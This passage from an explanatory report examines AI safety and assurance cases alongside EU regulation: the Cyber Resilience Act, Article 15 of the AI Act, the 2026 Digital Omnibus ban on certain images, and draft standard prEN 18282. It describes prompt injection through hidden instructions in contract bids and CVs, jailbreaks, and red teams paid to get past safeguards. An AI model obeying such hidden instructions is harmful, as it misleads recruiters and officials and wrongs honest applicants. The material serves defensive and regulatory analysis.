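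A team that wants its case to pass can fill in 50 cards about turbulence and none about the flaw that worries it. Assurance 2.0 therefore answers Leveson's criticism only if some of the people looking for defeaters gain nothing from the product's approval. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues pays its red team large sums for getting past the safeguards, and it could also pay outsiders for finding flaws in the argument.

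### Cases for systems that keep changing

Aircraft makers can largely stop revising a safety case once the design is fixed, but Lee and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for AI. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and there may be no agreed right answer to test against. If a company builds on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice, leaving the company with evidence about the old version.

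They propose templates for common situations and want developers to link claims to live measurements so that the safety case changes with the system. A regulator or an accredited outsider would check each version, and a public registry would keep the approved ones.

Where there is no agreed right answer, one safety case pattern compares the AI with whatever it replaces. One example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Officials disagree about bids too, so the developer might argue only that the system does no worse than they do. This argument is reasonable for honest bids. But if the comparison uses only honest bids, it provides no evidence about how the system handles a bid with hidden instructions to the AI, and the safety case would need a separate claim about that.

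### The Cyber Resilience Act

Most developers have no legal duty to write an assurance case, but two European laws will require many of them to show something similar.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, together with any processing on the maker's own servers that a product needs in order to work. An assistant that people install as an app would probably fall under it. The Act's first annex lists what products must do, including these two requirements:

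- They must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".
- They must protect the availability of "essential and basic functions, also after an incident", including against floods of traffic.

The first rule is a weak form of the claim that software has no vulnerabilities, and the second is a claim that the service keeps working under attack. The payment server that didn't check the length of notes would break the first rule if its maker knew about the flaw, even though customers' payments still went through. The server that had no such flaw but was overwhelmed by a flood of requests would have trouble meeting the second.

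The first requirement is achievable because it covers only known vulnerabilities. The Act also requires regular security tests, so makers can't comply by simply not looking for flaws. They must fix what they find without delay, and must normally keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years. As AI makes flaws easier to find, makers will know about more of them and will have to fix more to meet the same requirement.

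For the second requirement, makers must state the product's function themselves. The product's instructions must give its intended purpose, essential functionalities and security properties. The Act doesn't specify how much slower or less complete a function may become during an attack, so each maker decides this in a risk assessment. If a maker considers a requirement inapplicable, it must justify that in writing.

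It is unclear how the first requirement applies to AI models. Prompt injection is well known in the field to be exploitable. If it counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, a strict regulator could keep most email assistants off the market. If it doesn't, the requirement covers only the ordinary code around the model. The rule that products must limit the impact of an incident fits prompt injection better, since a guard like CaMeL limits the harm an injection can do.

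### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here mainly means coping with errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resisting attackers.

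DATUREX's *Recital 76* reproduces the EU AI Act's explanation of its cybersecurity requirement. Systems should be resilient against malicious outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's "use, behaviour, performance" or compromise its security. This wording presupposes that systems have vulnerabilities. Article 15 is therefore mainly about whether a system keeps working under attack, and a developer could satisfy it with a model that attackers sometimes fool, as long as the whole system withstands the attack well enough.

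A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the behaviour of the recruiter's CV-scoring system, so the system's maker has to deal with the attempt. Because the Act applies to a particular use, the system's function is easier to state than a general assistant's would be: it should give the CV the score it would have had without the hidden text. But the Act requires only a level of security "appropriate to the risks" and doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed.

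Jailbreaks are a harder case because the AI Act's next recital, also reproduced by DATUREX, refers to "unauthorised third parties", and the person behind a jailbreak is often an authorised user. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

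A rule in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deals with jailbreaks more directly. It bans marketing a system that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has reasonable safeguards that "reliably prevent" this. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them, and the maker must correct misuse that comes to light. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban takes effect.

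This rule is structured much like Clymer and colleagues' case. It specifies the harm, covers only attackers who don't make significant technical changes to the system, and requires a response after release. It has no equivalent of the threshold T. The law's introduction says only that safeguards should match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

| Instrument | No-vulnerability claim | Service-under-attack claim | Left undefined |
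|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safety case | Not made | In part: harm stays below a threshold, but nothing about serving honest users | The value of the threshold |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale, and quick fixes afterwards | Essential functions stay available | How much degradation is acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not required | Attackers do not alter the system's use, behaviour or performance | What level of resilience is appropriate |
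| 2026 ban on certain images | Not required | In part: safeguards reliably prevent one kind of output | How reliable is reliable enough |

### How the two laws fit together

The CV system might fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. To avoid duplication, the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI product that meets its requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus has copied this rule into the AI Act.

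The rule saves less work than it seems to, because the maker's formal declaration must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Under the AI Act, the risk assessment should consider AI-specific attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. A maker that patches the ordinary code but ignores hidden text in CVs therefore can't rely on the rule. The maker must also show accuracy and robustness separately.

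The EU postponed Article 15 in July 2026, days before it would have taken effect. It blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: makers report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: Article 15 for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
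| Cyber Resilience Act: the product requirements | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: Article 15 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Older products may be exempt for longer. If a maker lawfully sells the first copy of its CV system before the AI Act's deadline, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes that design. The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements likewise apply to older products only after a substantial modification, but its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities already covers them.

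### The missing standards

Neither law sets out how to test a CV system against hidden instructions. Technical standards are meant to fill such gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity among those the Commission has requested for the AI Act. According to an overview published by the Council of the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard may presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. In practice, the standards may therefore determine what developers have to show.

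According to StandICT.eu, the draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, covers ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, adversarial examples and other attacks on AI. It is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. Such criteria would come close to filling a gap in Article 15, though a developer would still need to choose a suitable goal.

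In June 2026 iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed the draft standard as unpublished. It had gone out for comment in May, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, the standards bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore still contain gaps in its criteria that experts found in the draft.
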